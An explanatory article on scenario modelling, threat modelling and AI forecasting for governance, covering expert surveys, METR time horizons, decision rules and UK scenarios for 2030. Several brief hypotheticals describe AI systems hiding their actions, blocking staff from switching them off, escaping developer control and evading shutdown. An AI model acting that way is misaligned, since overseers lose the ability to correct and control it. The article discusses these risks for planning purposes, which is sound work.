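# Scenario Modelling and Threat Modelling in AI Safety and Governance

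## What scenarios and threat models are

Scenario modelling is a way of preparing for the future by working out several courses it could take. Threat modelling is a way of preparing for a particular harm by tracing, step by step, how someone or something could cause it. In AI safety and governance, officials, AI developers and researchers use both, mostly because they have to decide on laws, safeguards and spending before anyone knows how capable AI systems will become or what people will do with them. Both practices are older than AI policy. Scenario modelling developed in Cold War military planning and the oil business, and threat modelling in computer security.

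People often confuse scenarios and threat models with each other and with forecasts. A criminal attack on a hospital's computer network, carried out partly with an AI system, illustrates the differences.

### One attack described three ways

A forecast states what will happen or by when, usually with a probability, in a form that people can later score. A forecast for the hospital example might give a 20% chance (an invented figure) that, before the end of 2028, an AI-assisted attack will force a large hospital in this country to turn away emergency patients for more than a day. A single outcome cannot show whether 20% was the right number, but people can judge a forecaster's record over a hundred such forecasts. However, a hospital manager learns very little from the number about what to do next.

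A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which its writers present as plausible but not necessarily likely. In *Anticipating Impacts*, a study of AI in the news media, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) judge scenarios by their plausibility and do not try to predict the future. A scenario for the hospital describes the wider world in which the attack is one event. In one scenario, by 2029 anyone can download a highly capable AI model and strip out its safeguards. Hospitals have merged their record systems to save money, police forces in different countries have stopped cooperating on cybercrime, and wards are too short of staff to go back to paper. In a second scenario, the best models might be available only through their developers, and hospitals might use AI to repair their own software within hours. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that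 planners build together to span the main uncertainties.

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. It leaves out most of the world and follows one causal chain. In general terms, the hospital chain looks like this:

| Step | What could break the chain there |
|---|---|
| A criminal group gets the use of a capable AI system | The developer admits only vetted users, and guards the model against theft |
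| The group gets the system to help with the attack | The developer trains the model to refuse, and monitors for suspicious use |
| The group finds a weakness and enters the network | The hospital repairs known weaknesses quickly |
| The intrusion spreads to systems that wards depend on | The hospital keeps clinical systems on separate networks |
| Staff lose records and equipment, and patients come to harm | Staff restore backups, and nearby hospitals take patients |

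The safeguards in the first three rows come from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), whose *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out how the developer Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm. They want threat modelling to describe realistically the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each, so that a developer can work out which of a model's abilities to test. If the chain depends on the AI system finding weaknesses that the criminals could not find alone, the developer writes tests for that ability and sets a capability threshold, a level at which stated safeguards must be in place. While the model is clearly below the threshold, the developer can argue that the chain already breaks at that link.

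Scenarios and threat models fit together because a scenario describes the conditions that make a threat more or less serious. If models can be downloaded, the criminals run them on their own machines, where the developer's monitoring does nothing, so almost all the protection has to come from the hospital's end of the chain. If models are restricted, the steps of the attack are the same, but the first two rows matter much more. Kilian (2024) argues more generally in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that wider forces such as commercial and geopolitical competition affect how severe direct threats are, for instance by pushing developers to release systems before testing them properly. Policymakers can therefore intervene well before an attack.

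Forecasts are needed again at this stage. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that a strategy will probably succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. In the hospital example, scenario work would show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the most capable models become free to download, and forecasters can try to estimate how likely that is.

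### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts scenarios into three types by the question a user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", exploratory scenarios "what can happen?", and normative scenarios "how can a specific target be reached?"

A predictive scenario for the hospital would describe the course of AI-assisted crime that its writers think most likely. An exploratory set would describe both the downloadable-model world and the restricted-model world without ranking them. A normative scenario would start with a target, such as ensuring that by 2032 cyberattacks no longer close emergency departments, and work backwards through the laws, budgets and software needed to reach it. Choosing that target requires a judgement about what should happen, which evidence about AI cannot settle.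 One study can contain more than one kind of scenario.

Whether predictive scenarios should count as scenarios is contested. *Scenario types and techniques* includes them because many practitioners use the word that way, but concedes that early scenario writers would not have called them scenarios. One reason for their reluctance is that a scenario is a string of events, and its probability falls with every event added. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). Yet Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a critique of fictional scenarios in security policy, warn that the more detailed and vivid a scenario about AI is, the more likely it will seem. A writer who offers a detailed story as a prediction should therefore expect to be wrong on the details, and a reader should ask which parts the writer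 is confident about.

Kieslich and colleagues prefer to assess the effects of AI with exploratory scenarios, which start from the present and branch into different possible futures. These scenarios suit a planner who has to prepare for several outcomes, but are less suited to one who has money for only one programme and so has to consider which outcomes are likely.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

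The classic reason for not attaching probabilities to everything comes from the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) reserves the word "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer with records of thousands of building fires knows roughly how many hospitals will burn, but not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. An attack by criminals using an AI system more capable than any that now exists is one such case.

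Knight added a qualification that matters for AI. Someone facing a one-off decision will still express an opinion as a probability, as if it were a count of successes over many trials, and act on it as on any other probability. People can therefore always give a number, but only some of these numbers are based on a record of similar cases.

Later research on planning, much of it on climate and infrastructure, widened the idea to deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how the system works. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, adds disagreement over how to value the outcomes. The hospital faces all of these problems. Specialists may disagree about how the system works, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They may also give very different odds of a serious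 attack, or differ on how to weigh the scientific value of freely available models against the danger to patients. Knight's distinction concerned missing statistics, whereas deep uncertainty can exist even when each expert is confident in a probability, if those probabilities conflict and nothing available can settle the disagreement.

Climate researchers have argued at length over a serious objection to leaving probabilities out, which is that if experts don't say how likely a scenario is, readers will supply their own, less well-informed guesses. Montgomery and Nelson give examples of both underreacting and overreacting to small probabilities. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely, in effect treating a small probability as zero. Under the later "one percent doctrine", officials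 treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, which added to the alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Scenarios guard against dismissing unlikely threats, but they encourage overreaction if people forget that plausible does not mean likely.

### Kahn, Wack and the security engineers

Herman Kahn, a physicist and military strategist, developed scenarios at RAND in the 1950s in the form of stories written as if by people in the future. His main subject was nuclear war between superpowers, which had no past record to extrapolate from. RAND's early scenarios also focused too heavily on one highly unlikely event. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely.

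Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where planners already knew of Kahn's method. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today. It mostly does, but the assumption makes them miss major shifts, which is when their clients need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

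Wack was almost as critical of most scenarios. An early exercise at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. Managers could not use these scenarios, which Wack called "first-generation", because they set out obvious uncertainties without giving a basis for judgement. Shell's planners improved their scenarios by studying what was already settled and what the main actors wanted. After heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, for example, an observer can confidently predict that the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. Similarly, Shell's planners reasoned that Iran would want higher prices more than higher output as its oil reserves began to run down. As a result, Shell's managers were prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though they had not known when it would happen.

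That success story comes largely from Shell's own people, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. Wack's complaint about obvious scenarios is more convincing. A grid that crosses fast or slow AI progress with strict or loose regulation would be first-generation work by his standard, unless its builders also asked what each government and company would do in each box, and why. Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, according to both Wack and a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review.

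Threat modelling has a different origin, in computer security. Software engineers write "use cases", short accounts of what a legitimate user does with a program. They also write "misuse cases", which describe what a hostile user might do. Microsoft's *Types of Scenario Tools* recommends these for working out potential threats and attacks. Engineers can then think like an attacker while the design can still change. AI developers have adopted this approach and extended it to cases where the attacker may be the AI system itself. Shah and colleagues, for example, draw on computer security for their defences against a badly behaved AI system. They propose to treat it as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing.

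### Where the harm comes from, and where the good comes from

Early writing on AI policy divided the dangers into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division considers only the last step in the causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition around a technology. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators had first blamed the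 car's vision system, but better vision software would not have removed these pressures.

A fourth kind covers AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, which most writers call misalignment, loss of control or rogue AI. According to Convergence Analysis, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses all four classes and calls the fourth "agential". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses close equivalents of the four classes under other names, as do Shah and colleagues.

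| Kind | A hospital example | Nearest term in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Nearest term in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals use an AI system to break into the network | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Accident | An AI tool misreads test results and puts an urgent patient at the back of the queue | Organizational risks | Mistakes |
| Structural | Hospitals under cost pressure all adopt the same untested AI system, and one fault stops them all | AI races | Structural risks |
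| Agential | An AI agent that runs the network hides its actions and blocks staff who try to switch it off | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |

The categories match only loosely. "Organizational risks" attributes harm to an institution's poor safety habits, while "mistakes" attributes it to an AI system that did not know its output would do harm. Real cases can also fit more than one category. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a human criminal to help it escape its developer's control. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and leave gaps.

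Threat models are least suited to structural harms. A threat model is useful when breaking one link stops the harm, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in structural cases, changing one party's behaviour barely changes the danger. If one hospital refuses the untested system, the others still buy it. Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their plan, partly because a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. That limit is reasonable for a company, but it means developers' threat models will be most detailed on misuse and misalignment. Governments have to cover the rest, and they need scenarios to do so because scenarios can show several parties reacting to one another.

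Planners need scenarios for AI's benefits as well. The AI that helps criminals find weaknesses in a hospital's software can also help the hospital repair them, and AI may bring earlier diagnosis and new medicines. A planner who works only from threat models will see the harms a restriction prevents but miss the benefits lost to it. This imbalance is worse because, as Montgomery and Nelson note, people weigh possible losses more heavily than possible gains, whatever the odds.

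Convergence Analysis calls an account of how the world avoids catastrophe a "theory of victory". It finds far less published work on these than on threat models, although it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. It also says a theory of victory should hold up over time. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be about 63%. A good outcome therefore needs to be described as carefully as a bad one, including how the risk keeps falling after the first success.

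## How well AI has been forecast, and what follows for planning

Scenario work ends with a choice about what to prepare for first, and people usually use forecasts to choose. How far they should trust those forecasts depends on how accurate past ones have been. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when machines will outdo people at every task, because it has not happened. But researchers can check whether experts answer that question consistently, and they can score shorter-term forecasts about test results, company revenue and dangerous abilities.

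### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The survey, run in autumn 2023, was the largest of its kind at the time, although only 15% of the people contacted took part. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the survey a year earlier, it reached 50% in 2060.

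A smaller group answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and put the 50% date for the full automation of labour at 2116 (2164 in the earlier survey). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the dates for tasks and occupations are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. They may also have allowed for the time employers would take to adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

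The wording of a single question changed the forecast by 17 years. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, puts the effect of such framing at ten to 15 years, less than the 17-year difference in the survey. (Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked and revised it.) The change of wording therefore moved the date further than a year of rapid AI progress did. The 13-year shift between surveys was still real, since both surveys used both wordings, and even the later answer of 34 years was earlier than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Wording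 may affect answers about risk even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

Over a longer period, survey estimates have moved later as well as earlier. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person, and found a median estimate of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050. The 50% date was 2061 in a 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 2060 again in 2022. Among a small panel of researchers who answered twice, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076 by 2019, though the change may be due to chance. The 2047 date thus returned to roughly the range Müller and Bostrom had found, but for a harder target than theirs.

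In 2023, respondents also gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its continuing panel of AI experts in November 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Unclear definitions can explain little of that gap, because a Millennium Prize problem is a far more precise target than high-level machine intelligence. The panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

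In their review, Sarma and colleagues treat the movement towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing power. In 2020, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. Some forecasters have moved to later dates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues call the methods independent, which is too generous, since they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and so may make the same mistakes.

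### Forecasts for 2025, scored

Shorter-range forecasts give a better test. The research group Epoch AI, with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all, and half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The first five rows below cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

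| Quantity | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
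| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, apart from Cybench. The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to about 24% while people were still answering. The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's baseline was out of date, but even forecasters who had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, which was at the high end of their growth rates, would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for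 revenue.

The forecasts of danger scored no better than guessing. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 65% for their ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, so lower is better. These three average 0.26, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but the weapons forecast is instructive because forecasters doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise, and that part of the threat model changed.

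Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better because they had more data to extrapolate. But benchmark forecasts have not always been good. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI scores on the MATH mathematics test and other benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that AI progressed faster than predicted by both the AI experts and the superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The superforecasters made the largest errors, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year.

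Computing power and investment are probably a firmer basis for plans. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a planner who extended that trend would have done well. Sarma and colleagues rate both computing power and investment "high" for robustness, and predictions of specific years "low". These ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate past forecasts were. No comparable test shows that people forecast the amount of investment accurately, and the revenue result is a reason to doubt that steady growth in one quantity makes related financial figures predictable.

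### METR's time horizons

Many recent forecasts of AI abilities start from the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to those times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however quickly the model works.

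In March 2025, METR estimated from data going back to 2019 that the longest horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Starting from 27 hours, two years of doubling every seven months gives about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 2,700 hours, well over a working year.

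Part of the change comes from the choice of period and tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR had also enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend line steeper. The lengths of the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, were the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

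Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, found this trend hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours looks close to her January median, but it comes from harder tasks, so we can't tell from it whether she was right in January or in March.

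The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Even a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

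The larger doubt for planning is that METR's time horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because the extrapolations use a separate index of AI ability to fill in horizons. But METR's own results also show a gap. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Takeoff scenarios depend on AI systems doing AI research, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Time horizons on checkable tasks are therefore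 good evidence of fast progress but much weaker evidence of when a takeoff would begin.

### Using forecasts to build scenarios

Sarma and colleagues conclude from a record like this that planners should stop arguing about what year AGI will arrive and use forecasts to structure scenarios. They compare AI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11, 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on how likely they are. These planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter greatly and would be hard to cope with, especially without preparation.

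Forecasts are still useful under this approach, because planners can use the reasons forecasters disagree to decide what to vary across scenarios. The review identifies three points of disagreement: whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up present methods, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it does much of AI research. A planner can build a scenario around each answer and watch for evidence that favours it. The planner then looks for measures that are worthwhile in every scenario, such as hiring technical staff and building the capacity to test AI models. Other measures make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules if dangerous systems are close, or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if they are not.

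A probability alone, as in the hospital example, gives little guidance on what to do next. Sarma and colleagues therefore want conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outcome would change under different policies. This seems right, and forecasters could start now, because conditional forecasts depend more on better questions than on better data.

The review's advice on when to act is less satisfactory. It recommends concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, but warns against committing in advance to a set response, because policy changed little when AI passed professional examinations and beat benchmarks meant to last for years. That history could equally support firmer commitments, since a government that has promised only to reassess can keep its promise without changing policy.

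Sarma and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether to plan around early AGI. Supporters argue that preparing too little could be disastrous, while preparing too much mostly means building useful institutions early. Opponents reply that premature rules favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that nobody will ever be able to count. They add that a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that do reasonably well in many futures. This supports building testing capacity, which is cheap and useful in almost any future, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that would help greatly in one future and do real damage in another.

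### Whether a planner can avoid probabilities

For such measures, a planner has to weigh one future against another. A planner who doesn't state probabilities still relies on them implicitly, and the choice of policy shows roughly what they must have been. In an invented example, a government can wait, adopt moderate safeguards or impose strict limits on AI. It considers futures of slow progress, continued progress and takeoff, and scores the result of each policy in each future, with higher scores for better results.

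| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −40 |
| Moderate safeguards | 8 | 6 | −5 |
| Strict limits | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The expected value of a policy is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each future. Suppose the government gives slow progress a probability of 0.80, continued progress 0.18 and takeoff 0.02. Waiting is then worth (0.80 × 10) + (0.18 × 4) + (0.02 × −40) = 7.92. Moderate safeguards are worth 7.38 and strict limits 2.14, so waiting is best. If the probabilities are instead 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, moderate safeguards are best at 5.55, compared with 1.95 for strict limits and 1.00 for waiting.

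The example also shows how precise the probabilities need to be. If slow and continued progress keep the same odds relative to each other as in the first case (80 to 18), waiting is best only when the probability of takeoff is below about 3.5%, and strict limits are best only when it is above about 52%. A minister who says 5% and an adviser who says 50% disagree widely about the future but should choose the same policy. A minister who accepts the scores and the other odds but prefers to wait is implicitly treating takeoff as less likely than about 3.5%, and writing that number down lets other people challenge it.

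People whose answers shift with the wording of a question may be unable to tell 2% from 5%, which gives the case against stating probabilities some force here too. But they can still compare how much they would lose by being wrong. A government loses 0.54 points if it adopts moderate safeguards and the first set of probabilities is correct, but 4.55 points, over eight times as much, if it waits and the second set is correct. This difference is the numerical argument for preparing early, and it depends on the scores as well as the probabilities. If a waiting government lost 10 points from takeoff instead of 40, waiting would be worth 5.50 under the second set of probabilities, nearly the same as moderate safeguards.

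Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a policy without using probabilities. It selects the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest. Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the best score available there. In takeoff, strict limits have the best score, 0, so waiting has a regret of 40 and moderate safeguards a regret of 5. Across all the futures, the largest regret is 5 for moderate safeguards, 8 for strict limits and 40 for waiting, so the rule selects moderate safeguards.

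The result depends on which futures the government has listed, though it seems to avoid the dispute over odds. Its advisers might add a severe takeoff that defeats moderate safeguards, with scores of −40 for waiting, −30 for moderate safeguards and 0 for strict limits. Or they might leave takeoff out as too speculative and add a medical boom, with scores of 30, 20 and 2 for the same three options.

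| Futures on the list | Largest regret: wait | Largest regret: moderate | Largest regret: strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, continued, takeoff | 40 | 5 | 8 | Moderate safeguards |
| The same, plus severe takeoff | 40 | 30 | 8 | Strict limits |
| Slow, continued, medical boom | 2 | 10 | 28 | Wait |

The same rule can therefore lead to any of the three policies. Leaving a future off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while a listed future counts in full, however unlikely it is. Expected value instead weights each future by its probability, so adding an unlikely one has less effect. If the government gives severe takeoff a 1% chance and lowers the chance of slow progress by one percentage point in the second set of probabilities, moderate safeguards still have by far the highest expected value, at 5.17, compared with 1.93 for strict limits and 0.50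 for waiting.

Analysts who practise robust decision making try to reduce this dependence by testing policies against a very large number of futures, though they still have to choose what to vary. A government that works with three or four scenarios has to justify its choice of scenarios as carefully as it would justify a forecast.

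## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The British government has twice published a small set of AI scenarios along with the method it used to choose them. Civil servants built the first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The Office published it in April 2025 and an updated set in June 2026. Departments test policies against these scenarios, so the choice of five futures affects which weaknesses they can find.

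### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the first set. The Office used workshops and desk research to list 27 uncertain factors, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, the Office described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. This gave 32 possible combinations, too many to write up or use.

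To reduce the 32 combinations, the Office used morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible values of several factors, combine them, and remove the inconsistent combinations. Analysts can compare two values at a time instead of judging each future as a whole. If two values cannot occur together, they remove every combination that contains both. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to compare, and each rejected pair rules out eight of the 32 combinations. Comparing pairs saves little work at this size, but it saves much more on larger problems. For example, six factors with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

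Capability and access are one such pair of factors. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because the most capable models would probably need computing power and data that only big companies could afford. They thought low capability fitted best with open access, because open-source developers can catch up when progress stalls. The table shows the chosen scenarios' scores for capability and open access on a scale from 1 to 5.

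| | Controlled access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Lower capability | Weaker fit: AI Disappoints (1, 1) | Best fit: no chosen scenario at this extreme |
| Higher capability | Best fit: AI Disrupts the Workforce (4, 1), Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5, 1) | Weaker fit: Unpredictable Advanced AI (5, 5) |

The fifth scenario, AI "Wild West", has open access and middling capability (3, 5). The Office therefore kept a scenario in each of the weaker-fitting cells. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow AI systems into highly capable agents that need less computing power and data, and the big companies take weeks to catch up. That breakthrough makes high capability compatible with open access. Analysts can use a consistency check to find combinations that need a special explanation, but they still have to decide whether to believe that explanation.

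This process left 13 combinations, and the experts voted on them to help the Office pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for discussion, but it isn't evidence that the five are more likely than the other eight. A policy that works in all five might fail in one of the others.

The Office also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. They liked AI Disappoints best, and one said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The Office put this down partly to its deliberate choice to leave out any largely favourable future. However, participants had also expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

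### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which keeps the framework of the office's first set of scenarios but rewrites all the scenarios. Labour displacement, previously part of the uncertainty about how widely people use AI, becomes a sixth critical uncertainty, because a company can use AI heavily and keep all its staff if it chooses to produce more. The report also adds a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The other four scenarios each have a close predecessor in the first set.

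| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from 1 to 5, as in the first set, and cover the range the Office considers plausible for 2030, so even AI with a capability score of 1 is much more capable than the AI of mid-2026. High scores are not always good. A 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers, and a 5 for distribution means almost anyone, including criminals, can use or download models close to the best.

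In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data (capability 1). A fall in the AI market that year pushes them to compete on price, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, move closer to the best closed ones (distribution 3, although an annex to the report gives 2). Defenders mostly keep up with attackers (security 4). Companies use AI widely but give it little autonomy (adoption 1), and job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles (displacement 1). The United States and China compete without serious escalation (cooperation 3). The main benefits are cheap AI, some help with drug discovery and time to adapt. But the economy gains little, hostile states use AI agents to sway voters, and many young people come to depend on AI companions.

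AI has the same capability score in Open Frontier as in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Businesses can adapt the open models at very little cost, productivity rises considerably, and countries such as Britain depend less on American companies. Attackers also use the open models, removing their safeguards and running cyber campaigns that last weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Comparing the two scenarios shows how much harm wider access could do even if progress slows.

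Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of the work a person could do remotely, and patients get better diagnosis and treatment. In Augmented Growth, laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most companies use AI to increase output, unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. The harms are slower to appear. Many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails, and governments cannot be sure that others are following the agreed safety standards.

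In Transformation Economy, most companies use AI to replace staff. AI systems generally act as intended and expert advice becomes cheap, but only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels and households spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that Britain expected from AI. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so much of the profit goes abroad. AI has the same ability in Augmented Growth, and the outcomes differ because companies, workers and governments respond differently, which makes the contrast useful to a finance ministry. Pierre Wack wanted scenarios to explain what the main actors would do, and this contrast probably meets that aim.

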